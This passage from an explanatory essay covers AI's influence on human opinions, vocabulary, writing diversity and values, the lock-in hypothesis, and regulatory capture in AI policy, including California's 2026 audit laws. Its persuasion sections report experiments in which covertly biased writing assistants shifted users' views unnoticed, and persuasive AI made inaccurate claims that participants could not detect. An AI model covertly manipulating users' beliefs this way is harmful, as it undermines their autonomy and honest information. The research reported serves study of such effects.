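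So far the AI has stayed the same. In practice, developers retrain their models on newer human text, some of it written by people whom earlier models influenced, so a depends on p. The table shows what happens under different assumptions about retraining.

| How the AI's answers change | p after ten periods | p in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| They stay at 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| They start at 0.8 and close a tenth of their gap with people each period | 0.63 | 0.65 |
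| They match people's views exactly from the start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| They match people's views, but training then closes 60 per cent of the distance to full support | 0.73 | 1.00 |

If the AI's lean comes only from old text, retraining weakens the drift, because the AI's views and people's views converge at a point between where they started. If the lean comes from how developers train each new model, retraining removes the limit on the drift. Each new model then leans somewhat further than people do, and people keep following until everyone agrees.

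An AI might instead give whichever answer most people already favour. A small initial difference would then decide which view takes over. If 55 per cent of people held a view at the start, 84 per cent would hold it after ten periods, while a view that started at 45 per cent would fall to 16 per cent.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports a laboratory experiment that produced this kind of amplification. Participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and an AI trained on such judgements exaggerated people's slight tendency to answer "sad". New participants then saw the AI's answers and could revise their own. They changed 33 per cent of their answers when the AI disagreed, compared with 0.3 per cent when it agreed. Their own bias towards "sad" also grew. People may change their judgements more easily about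 faces than about right and wrong.

### Words that pass from AI into speech

Early versions of ChatGPT used some words, such as "delve", far more often than people did, so the spread of those words can help trace AI's influence. Their spread in writing is hard to interpret, because writers can paste in AI text without adopting its vocabulary. Unscripted conversation avoids this problem, because speakers have to produce the words themselves.

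Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied podcasts in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, and have since extended their data to April 2026. They used a classifier to pick out 824,634 episodes of spontaneous conversation. They predicted the use of each word that ChatGPT favours from words that it does not favour but whose use had followed a similar path before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared 44 per cent more often than predicted in science and technology podcasts. The rise was just over 30 per cent in education and business podcasts and a weak 9 per cent in a sample of all categories. In sports podcasts, the word became slightly less common.

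In mid-2024 people began to use "delve" less. Its use fell to 15 per cent below the predicted level in science and technology podcasts and 30 per cent below in business podcasts. By then the word was a well-known sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models also used it less. Other words, including "boast" and "meticulous", remained more common. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, but the rise was statistically credible for only 13. Words that ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer.

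Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent, and only 15 participants had noticed the pattern. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found a similar shift in word choice among researchers, who used words such as "significant" more often in their papers and conference talks.

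More frequent use of "delve" harms nobody, but it is good evidence that people absorb things from AI and repeat them without its help. The recursion does not account for the word's later decline, which may have happened because people abandon a word once it marks them as AI users. They may find it much harder to recognise that a view about honesty or childhood came from an AI, and so have less reason to resist it.

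### Writing that becomes more alike

AI can improve each person's work while reducing the variety of work overall. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write very short stories and let some of them get story ideas from a language model. Readers judged the stories written with AI ideas to be more creative, better written and more enjoyable, with the largest gains among less creative writers. But these stories were more similar to one another than the stories people wrote alone were. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma. It has the same structure as the two developers' game, because each writer gains from using the AI while readers lose variety.

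Other results are harder to interpret. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes research in which human essays added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as GPT-4's essays did. GPT-4 wrote its essays alone, so this shows what would happen if people handed over their writing completely. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites a study of 52,000 chess players whose openings became more similar as they learned from chess programs. The players also improved, and they may have converged because some openings are better, so the greater similarity is not in itself a loss.

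The most detailed evidence on differences between cultures comes from Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and to email their boss asking for two weeks' leave. About half received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between Indian and American essays was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. The change came more from Indians writing like Americans than the reverse.

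Agarwal and colleagues compared 6,960 pairs of essays, but each essay appears in many pairs, so their statistical test makes the rise in similarity look more certain than it is. A separate test supports the same conclusion. A program trained to tell Indian from American essays was right about 91 per cent of those written without AI and 84 per cent of those written with it. On the emails alone, which don't mention food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 83 per cent without AI to 60 per cent with it, not far above guessing. One Indian participant who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and setting off crackers over four days. Another, who wrote with AI, described family gatherings and a time of "happiness and warmth".

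The experiment gives only weak evidence that the participants' tastes changed. No Indian participant chose sushi as a favourite food without AI, while three of the 36 essays written with AI mentioned it, and the AI often suggested it first. The share who wrote about Christmas barely changed (3 of 24 without AI, 5 of 36 with it). Agarwal and colleagues consider these numbers too small for firm conclusions. The AI also supplied about half of the text in the Indian participants' essays. The essays show what people accept while using AI, but nobody checked how they wrote a week later without it.

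Some experiments have found the opposite effect on variety. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), participants looked at example ideas before suggesting new uses for everyday objects. When many of the examples came from AI, people's own ideas became more diverse, and their average creativity did not change. This result probably differs from Doshi and Hauser's because these participants saw AI ideas mixed in with human ones, so the AI added another source of ideas, whereas Doshi and Hauser's writers all got help from the same model.

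*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment with 300 plots that an AI wrote in ten personas. It suggests that variety falls because everyone receives the same version of the AI, not because of AI use itself, so developers could reduce the loss by varying the AI's persona. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) adds that earlier studies tested only a few fixed combinations of tasks, AI systems and users, so their results may not apply to others.

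### Opinions and how long the changes last

Opinions can shift even when nobody sets out to persuade. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone, while the others received suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had instructed to argue for one side. People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely to defend it in their posts. In a later survey, 45 per cent of them said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. An assistant that criticised social media moved opinions by a similar amount in the other direction.

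Few participants noticed the bias. Only 10 per cent of those whose views the assistant supported called its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30 per cent of those it contradicted. A shift of this size after one short task would mean an m of about 0.2 in the recursion. This estimate is far too high for everyday use, because Jakesch and colleagues made the model strongly biased and asked for people's opinions in the same session.

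GPT-3 is now an old model, but newer work by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others had a similar result. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in March 2026, describes two experiments with 2,582 people in which participants' attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. The issues included the death penalty, standardised tests in schools and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that telling people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift.

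*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible reason. People who write with AI suggestions spend less effort remembering their own ideas and more evaluating the AI's. A woman who opposes the death penalty because of a wrongful conviction in her town may never think of that case if a different argument is already on the screen.

AI is even more effective when someone instructs it to persuade. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In most of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Some of the human persuaders were debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. After choosing the issues and preparing for about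 eight hours, they moved people 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. The AI moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers increased donations by about 7 pence per person and the AI by 21 pence.

The AI's advantage came largely from the amount of information it supplied, about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than coached debaters. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes other experiments in which factual detail mattered more than tailoring a message to the individual, although the evidence on tailoring is mixed. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making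 things up.

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, and 2,782 people from the policy experiments rated the same proposals. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations.

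A small lasting effect could still matter if people talk to AI every day. Suppose the recursion also includes forgetting, which moves the share of people who hold the view three-tenths of the way back to 0.5 each period. The share then settles at 0.575 instead of 0.8, so forgetting limits drift but does not prevent it. If people stop using AI, the share returns to 0.5.

Participants in an experiment may return to their earlier views partly because their friends, families and newspapers have not changed. If everyone used the same few assistants, those influences would drift too, and people would be less likely to return to their earlier views. An experiment that changes a few thousand people in an otherwise unchanged society can therefore underestimate how long a society-wide change would last. But it can also overestimate the size of the change, because the effects of opposing AI systems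 might cancel out and few people choose to spend 15 minutes being persuaded about policy.

### The lock-in hypothesis

Lock-in happens when one set of beliefs becomes dominant and the alternatives nearly disappear. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) argues that AI could cause this because models learn beliefs from people, repeat them to people and then learn them again.

The formal model has one AI and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same quantity. Each person measures it repeatedly, with random error. The people tell the AI what they believe, and it combines their beliefs and reports the result to everyone. Each person treats this report as fresh evidence, although it already includes what that person told the AI. Everyone therefore counts the same evidence repeatedly and becomes too confident.

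Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. Qiu and colleagues prove that the population is certain to settle on a false belief if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

If the condition isn't met, everyone eventually learns the truth. With 100 people and both trust weights at 0.1, the left-hand side is exactly 1. Even slightly more trust would lock in an error, so Qiu and colleagues call the condition relatively weak.

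The condition for lock-in is weak only if the AI adds up people's confidence. If it averages their confidence instead, so that λ₁ is 1/(N − 1), the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, which means people must trust the AI more than they trust themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each voice less weight in a larger group. Whether lock-in follows therefore depends on how AI companies combine what they learn from millions of users.

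Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. The copies held opinions taken from a Reddit forum and consulted an "authority" that only summarised the group's own views. On all four topics tested, the group moved close to one extreme. The copies received no new evidence from outside the group that could have corrected them.

They then looked for early signs of lock-in in 837,989 real conversations with ChatGPT, collected over about a year. They measured how closely related the concepts in users' messages were, focusing on concepts to do with morality, politics and religion. Over time, these concepts became less diverse among GPT-4 users but more diverse among GPT-3.5 users. On their main measure, diversity turned downwards after each of the three model updates they could study. When they followed the most active users individually,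 all six measures again pointed to less diversity after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and say they do not know why the drops occurred. The data fit the hypothesis but don't show that anyone's values changed, because an update might change what people use the model for without changing what they believe. For example, someone who starts asking only for help with job applications will mention fewer moral concepts but may hold the same moral views.

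### Evidence on values

Researchers rarely measure values directly. Agarwal and colleagues gave their participants a standard questionnaire on ten values, including tradition, achievement and conformity, but they used it to confirm that the Indian and American participants differed, not to test the effect of the AI. The two groups differed on eight of the ten values. AI help with four short pieces of writing would probably not change how much someone values tradition anyway.

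In 2023 Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl showed people ChatGPT's advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save five. Participants tended to follow the advice whichever side it took, and most believed they would have given the same answer without it. But a person can change her answer to one dilemma without changing her general view about killing.

Television offers better evidence that a new medium can change values. Robert Jensen and Emily Oster, in *The Power of TV* (2009), followed villages in five Indian regions from 2001 to 2003, as some of them got cable television. After cable arrived, women named fewer situations in which they thought it acceptable for a husband to beat his wife, and fewer of them said they wanted their next child to be a boy. Many of the popular programmes showed city families in which women had more freedom. The women's answers may have changed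 partly because they had learned what an interviewer from the city would like to hear, but Jensen and Oster also found changes in behaviour, including fewer births.

A similar study of AI would compare places or groups that adopted assistants at different times and survey their values over several years. This is becoming harder as fewer groups remain without assistants.

### By which values is a change a harm?

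Television changed people's values in the Indian villages without their agreement, and most readers will probably be glad that it did. If AI changes values in the same way, someone has to decide which changes are harmful and by what standard, and better data cannot settle that question.

One way to judge a change in values is by the values people hold now. People have no others to decide with, and a company that wanted to replace those values would need a good reason. But the spread of religious toleration would have failed this test, as would more recent changes that most people now welcome. In 1996, 27 per cent of Americans told Gallup pollsters that the law should recognise same-sex marriage, and by the early 2020s about 70 per cent did. A defender can reply that many opponents in 1996 also valued fairness and were willing to reconsider. But then their values at the time conflicted, and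 something else has to determine which should take priority.

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul finds a similar difficulty in individual lives. When someone is deciding whether to have a child, their present preferences may be a poor guide, because parenthood will change them. Their future preferences don't settle the matter either, since those depend on the choice.

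Judging values by reflective endorsement, meaning whether people would accept them after careful, well-informed thought, avoids some of this difficulty. This standard allows for moral progress, and manipulation still counts as wrong if people would resent it once they understood it. However, a strong enough influence can also change what people accept on reflection. For example, a man raised to obey may think hard about obedience and approve of it. The philosopher John Christman proposed in 1991 that people should also be able to accept how they came to hold a value, once they know the history.

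The experiments by Williams-Ceci and others show how hard this would be to apply. Participants' attitudes stayed shifted even though they learned that the assistant was biased. They may have decided that its arguments were good or been unable to undo its influence, and their answers would look the same either way. People also cannot endorse an alternative that never occurs to them. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) argues that AI can make existing social arrangements seem inevitable and so discourage people from imagining that they could change them. And many people will use AI to help them reflect, which gives it influence over both the test and the values being tested.

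Others would judge a change by how it came about, and would call the process fair if people meet competing arguments, know who is trying to influence them and remain free to keep their old views. This standard does not require agreement on the right values, and researchers can check parts of it. The assistants that Jakesch and colleagues tested fail it because most users did not notice the bias. The persuasive AI that Hackenburg and colleagues tested is harder to judge, because it offered reasons and information, as a fair persuader should, but people could not tell which of its claims were accurate.

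Fair process also has limits as a test of value change. People can debate openly and still adopt cruel values. Every upbringing would fail the test, because parents shape their children's values before the children can compare alternatives. Ideas of fairness can also drift, so people who have taken AI's advice all their lives may see nothing unfair in doing so.

Qiu and colleagues' concern about lock-in suggests the more modest aim of keeping a society able to notice and correct its mistakes, whatever the right values turn out to be. This aim is a reason to preserve some variety of views, but it leaves open how much and what kind, since a society loses little when nobody defends slavery any more.

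These standards lead to the same conclusion in some cases. If a company secretly trained its assistant to make people care less about privacy, users could object that the change conflicts with their present values, that they would reject it on reflection, and that the process was unfair. The standards lead to different conclusions about the parents who once let their children roam but, after twenty years of patient and honest advice from AI, prefer to supervise them closely. By the parents' old values, this change is a loss. But they may have changed their minds through a fair process, and whether they would endorse the change on reflection depends partly on whether they can still imagine raising a child the old way.

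## Case and document studies of state capture

When people disagree about which changes to accept, as they would over drifting values, legislatures and regulators usually have to decide, and state capture corrupts their decisions. It leaves more documents than value drift does, including drafts of bills, letters from trade associations and registers of lobbyists. But a company may write the same letter whether it supports a rule because the rule is good or because it is profitable.

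### Buying laws and acquiring regulation

*Seize the state, seize the day*, a 2000 World Bank paper by Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, studied firms in 22 countries that were leaving communism. It defined state capture as firms shaping laws and rules through private payments to officials and politicians. An importer who pays members of parliament to lower a tariff is engaged in capture, while one who bribes a customs officer to release a container is engaged in administrative corruption, because the rules stay the same. The paper called it influence when firms shape the rules without paying anyone.

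The survey asked managers how much the sale of parliamentary votes, decrees and court rulings had affected their business, because few would admit to buying a law themselves. On the resulting index, 41 per cent of firms in Azerbaijan reported significant effects, compared with 7 per cent in Hungary. Large old firms with ties to the state tended to have influence already, while newer firms paid for it. The firms that paid performed better, but only in countries where capture was common, and the rest of the economy suffered. A low score does not mean that a government serves the public. Belarus scored only 8 per cent, perhaps because its president had left parliament with little power that firms could buy.

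By this definition, most corporate lobbying on AI in the United States is influence, since it is legal and companies disclose much of it. *State Capture and Inequality* (2021) uses a broader definition, in which narrow groups take control of the institutions that make public policy and exclude others whom those institutions should serve. That definition covers the hospital supplier in the earlier example, which lent the committee an expert and paid nobody.

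The economist George Stigler described capture by regulated industries in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which then works mainly for its benefit. His examples included occupational licences, which keep newcomers out of a trade. Stigler inferred a rule's purpose from its effects, so if a licensing law raised barbers' incomes, he would conclude that its makers intended this.

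### A standard of proof

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, consider it far too easy to infer capture from who benefits. They quote the economist Roger Noll, who noted that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. A law requiring seat belts helps seat belt makers, but it may still be a good law.

A quotation predicting capture does not prove that it happened. In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, an early federal regulator. Olney predicted that the commission would satisfy the public's demand for supervision while increasingly adopting the railways' view. Scholars have often quoted his letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss note that it shows only what one interested lawyer expected.

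They define regulatory capture as an industry deliberately and repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Someone who claims that capture has occurred should therefore

1. say what the public interest required, in terms definite enough for others to dispute;
2. show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest; and
3. show that the industry intended this move and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

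Few cases meet this standard. Carpenter and Moss think the closest American example may be the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled which airlines could enter the market, but even there they consider it unproven that the industry helped cause the policy. To identify the public interest, Carpenter suggests in ProMarket, a University of Chicago online publication, one can start from the aims that legislators wrote into law. This works for an agency that applies an existing law, but not when companies may have influenced the law itself.

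Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if abolishing or completely replacing the regulation would be better. They call capture corrosive when firms weaken rules or their enforcement. Stigler's followers mostly worried about firms that used regulation to keep out competitors, and often recommended deregulation. That advice is risky when capture is corrosive, because deregulation may be what the firms wanted.

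South Africa's Zondo Commission, a public inquiry, obtained the kind of evidence this standard requires. In 2022 it reported that the consulting firm Bain had helped plan a damaging reorganisation of the national tax service. The commission had company documents and testimony from a former Bain partner, so it did not have to infer motives from results. Bain apologised and repaid its fees but denied knowingly taking part in state capture.

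Requiring evidence of intent protects companies from careless accusations, but it fits structural risk badly. Suppose 50 companies each win a small exemption for reasons that seem fair at the time, and together the exemptions leave the public with little protection. No company intended that result, so investigators who examined the exemptions one at a time might find no capture. Carpenter and Moss would reply that without evidence of intent, one cannot tell capture from error, coincidence or a policy that happens to help an industry. That is a good reason to require such evidence before accusing someone of capture, but a series of cases without it does not show that the state is free from slow, unplanned capture.

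### Five routes to the same exemption

Firms can influence a government by paying or lobbying it, exchanging staff with it, controlling the information it uses, sharing its officials' outlook, or becoming a supplier it cannot easily replace. In the hospital example, based on Grossman and Helpman's lobbying game, the supplier could pay just over 8 for an exemption that meant a gain of 12 for itself and a loss of 20 for patients. To show how the routes differ, the table changes one feature of that example at a time, again with invented numbers.

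| Route | What changes | What the supplier must pay |
|---|---|---|
| Payment and lobbying | Nothing | Just over 8 |
| Movement of staff | The supplier offers an official a future job | A job worth just over 8 |
| Information and expertise | The committee believes that patients lose only 10 | Nothing |
| Shared outlook | The committee gives welfare half as much weight as before | Just over 4 |
| Dependence on the supplier | A refusal would leave hospitals without the system, at a cost of 15 | Nothing |

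The game explains the payment in the first row, and a modeller can represent a promised job as a delayed payment. The modeller can also use the game to calculate the results in the other rows, but only after changing a number that is fixed in the game. Two of the routes require no payment, so a register of lobbying expenses would not reveal them.

Interest groups can gain influence through former government staff as well as by promising jobs to current ones. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen studied American lobbyists who had worked for a senator. When that senator left office, the lobbyist's revenue fell by 24 per cent. The lobbyist still knew as much about policy, so clients must have been paying partly for access to the senator.

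Control of information matters especially for AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Officials who know they don't understand the technology ask for help from people who do, many of whom work for the companies concerned. Some game-theory models include a biased adviser whose information the decision-maker learns to discount. These models describe the problem better than a lobbying game does, but an official can discount advice only if she knows which way the adviser leans. She may also never hear about a risk that no company has studied.

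Legal scholar James Kwak uses the term "cultural capture" for the way regulators can come to think like the industry because they identify with its people, admire their status or know them socially. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, this is capture only if firms deliberately encouraged the outlook for their own benefit and the public suffered. The definition therefore excludes a regulator who adopted the industry's assumptions at university, although she might make the same decisions as one whom firms had influenced.

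In the last row, the committee cares about patients as much as before, but it grants the exemption because the public loses 8 if it does and 15 if it refuses. This is the same bargaining problem as the one between the worker and the firm, with the state as the party whose outside option has become worse.

### Evidence of influence on AI policy

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts mainly feared that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favoured some aims over others. So they worried more about corrosive capture than about the barriers to competition that Stigler's followers emphasised. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials discuss, and 13 mentioned advocacy. Ten mentioned influence over academic research,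 nine the management of information, and seven cultural capture through the companies' high status. These numbers reflect what the experts had noticed or suspected, and Wei and colleagues did not test whether any of this influence changed a law.

Official filings show spending on the more visible routes. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000 to about $3 million over the same years. Meta, which lobbies on many subjects besides AI, spent over $24 million in 2024. Even the largest of these sums is small compared with what the companies could gain or lose through regulation. In Grossman and Helpman's game, a small payment can buy a policy only if the policy does little harm or the government cares little about the harm. The companies may also get more influence from their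 expertise than from their money, or may not be getting what they want.

Spending on elections is larger. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. An analyst who treated the AI industry as one player would miss this conflict. But voters who support neither side have no comparable fund, and both sides may neglect questions that no AI company cares about.

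The clearest attempt to weaken regulation concerned state laws. Carpenter and Moss describe how federal officials used preemption, in which national rules override state ones, to deregulate mortgage lending before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from the growing number of state AI bills. The House then passed a ten-year halt on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. In September 2026, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, leading AI executives met Trump to endorse a federal approach that favours self-regulation.

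These events are evidence of intent and action, but not of control over the result, since the companies' allies lost badly in the Senate. People can also reasonably disagree about what would serve the public interest, because complying with 50 different sets of rules is expensive, especially for small firms, and a single national law could be better. Overriding the state laws without passing a national one is harder to defend on those grounds.

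The evidence on staff moving between the AI industry and government is mostly about individuals. Michael Kratsios left Scale AI to direct the White House's science and technology office in 2025. The venture capitalist David Sacks became Trump's adviser on AI while keeping a role at his investment firm. The New York Times reported that he still had hundreds of investments in companies with ties to AI. Sacks denied a conflict of interest, and the White House had given him ethics waivers. Appointments alone are weak evidence of capture, because a government that hired no one from the industry would have trouble finding people who understand AI.

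Governments are also starting to depend on AI suppliers. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The following month, OpenAI and Anthropic offered federal agencies a year's access to their assistants for $1. The low price lets staff build their routines around a product before the full price applies, though the motive may be public spirit or ordinary marketing. Britain's competition authority found in 2025 that fewer than 1 per cent of customers changed their cloud provider each year.

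In February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products but allowed up to six months for the change, and Anthropic challenged the decision in court. The government evidently could not replace the models immediately. But it had other suppliers and was willing to punish Anthropic, so its dependence on the AI industry as a whole did not let one company set terms.

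### Concentrated power or many interests

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, considers the concentration of power the central problem of AI policy. In *Confronting Tech Power* (2023), it argued that a few companies have lasting advantages in data and computing power, and have persuaded governments that national strength depends on their success, which helps them resist regulation. Its later report *Artificial Power* (2025) adds that putting AI into every part of life gives these companies power beyond their wealth. AI Now is also wary of audits, because auditors may focus on narrow technical faults while the companies still decide what gets built. It prefers measures that restrict the companies directly and make them prove their products are safe.

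*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns about the risks of a powerful central regulator. It argues that large technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules that would shut out competitors in recent decades, though they have often used existing rules to their advantage. It expects pressure from many other groups whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers, universities, health care providers and media companies. A regulator might therefore protect lawyers from AI legal advice that would help the public. The paper proposes that private bodies, under government oversight, certify AI developers that volunteer. Certified developers would get some protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI.

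The claim about competitors has at least one counterexample. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for an agency to license the most capable AI models, which might have slowed new rivals. By 2025 he was telling senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Both testimonies can fit AI Now's account, because a leading company may gain either from a licence that its rivals struggle to get or from having no licences at all. But an account that fits opposite positions equally well needs further evidence. AI Now establishes that the companies have the means and a motive to influence policy, but finding out whether they succeeded, and at whose expense, requires studying each law separately.

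### California's audit laws of 2026

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, Assembly Bill (AB) 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register from 2029. Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work, or audit a company if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. Senate Bill (SB) 813 lets the state designate auditors with proven expertise as "independent verification organizations". Neither law requires AI companies to be audited.

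SB 813 changed a great deal on the way. The table compares five versions.

| Version | Who would approve the auditors | How a certificate or audit would help a developer sued for harm |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General | Complete defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Attorney General | Courts would presume that the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise |
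| January 2026 | New state commission | No special protection |
| July 2026 | State agency, using criteria from a new commission | Courts could consider the audit but would not have to accept it |
| September 2026 (final) | State agency, with no commission | Same as July 2026 |

The earliest version of SB 813 looks most like capture. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), warned that immunity from lawsuits makes companies less careful and leaves injured people to bear the cost. Private certifiers would have audited their own independence from the industry, and the Attorney General could not have changed their plans. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier and told the committee that probably only a handful of organisations were qualified.

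However, Fathom was a would-be certifier, not one of the AI developers that the bill would have protected. The California Chamber of Commerce, which represents business, opposed the immunity bill, as did the lawyers who represent injured consumers. The protection then shrank with each revision. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a weaker presumption of reasonable care, and the drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that legislators deleted that too. By January, according to the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), the bill had become a plan for a public commission. The changes to liability therefore moved the bill away from what developers would be expected to want.

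The bill moved the other way on standards. The July version would have created a commission of at least seven members, including representatives of AI businesses, workers and civil society, to write safety standards for auditors to apply. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have the expertise to set standards for so many industries. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), drops the commission and instead requires the agency to consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It also lets auditors accept market-rate payment from the companies they assess, provided the payment does not depend on the result.

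Applying Carpenter and Moss's standard starts with defining the public interest, and there are at least two reasonable accounts of it. One is that the public needs compulsory audits by people whom AI companies do not pay. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports the part about payment. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied factories that chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was usually higher. The researchers assigned other auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more honestly, and the factories they inspected polluted less. California's ban on payment by results may not be enough, since an auditor who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason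 to please the client.

On the other account, the state should create a competent auditing profession before it requires audits. In a letter quoted by the Assembly committee, the Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called the existing AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". If that is right, compulsory audits would at first produce many certificates of little value. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, also points out that independent evaluation was a main recommendation of the governor's expert panel. So legislators had a reason, independent of any company's wishes, to pass this law.

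Whether policy moved away from the public interest depends partly on what the final law is compared with. It is weaker than the July draft, but it gives injured people more protection than the March 2025 draft and creates oversight of auditors where none existed. Even if companies caused the commission's removal, this would probably be weak capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because the public is still better off than with no law.

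The evidence on intent and action is the weakest part of the case. Legislators removed the commission after the Chamber criticised it, but they may have had other reasons. The July draft already provided for a separate online safety commission to take over the work, so that California would not have two similar bodies. The available record doesn't show who asked for the final change.

OpenAI's support for SB 813 adds little evidence of capture. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the company endorsed both AI auditing bills in a blog post on the day Newsom signed them. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among SB 813's registered supporters in July. According to LegiScan's *CA SB813*, the Assembly passed the bill 67 to 6 in the final votes, and no senator voted against it. Other parts of the industry opposed it to the end. BSA, a software trade association, complained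 that the bill set few objective minimum qualifications for auditors, an objection that a consumer group might also raise.

OpenAI may have supported the laws because it thought them good. A developer that takes safety seriously benefits when outsiders can verify this, and suffers if a careless rival causes a disaster that turns the public against AI. These reasons are self-interested, but the public shares the interest. Alternatively, companies may prefer a voluntary system because it makes a compulsory one seem unnecessary, as Olney hoped railway supervision would.

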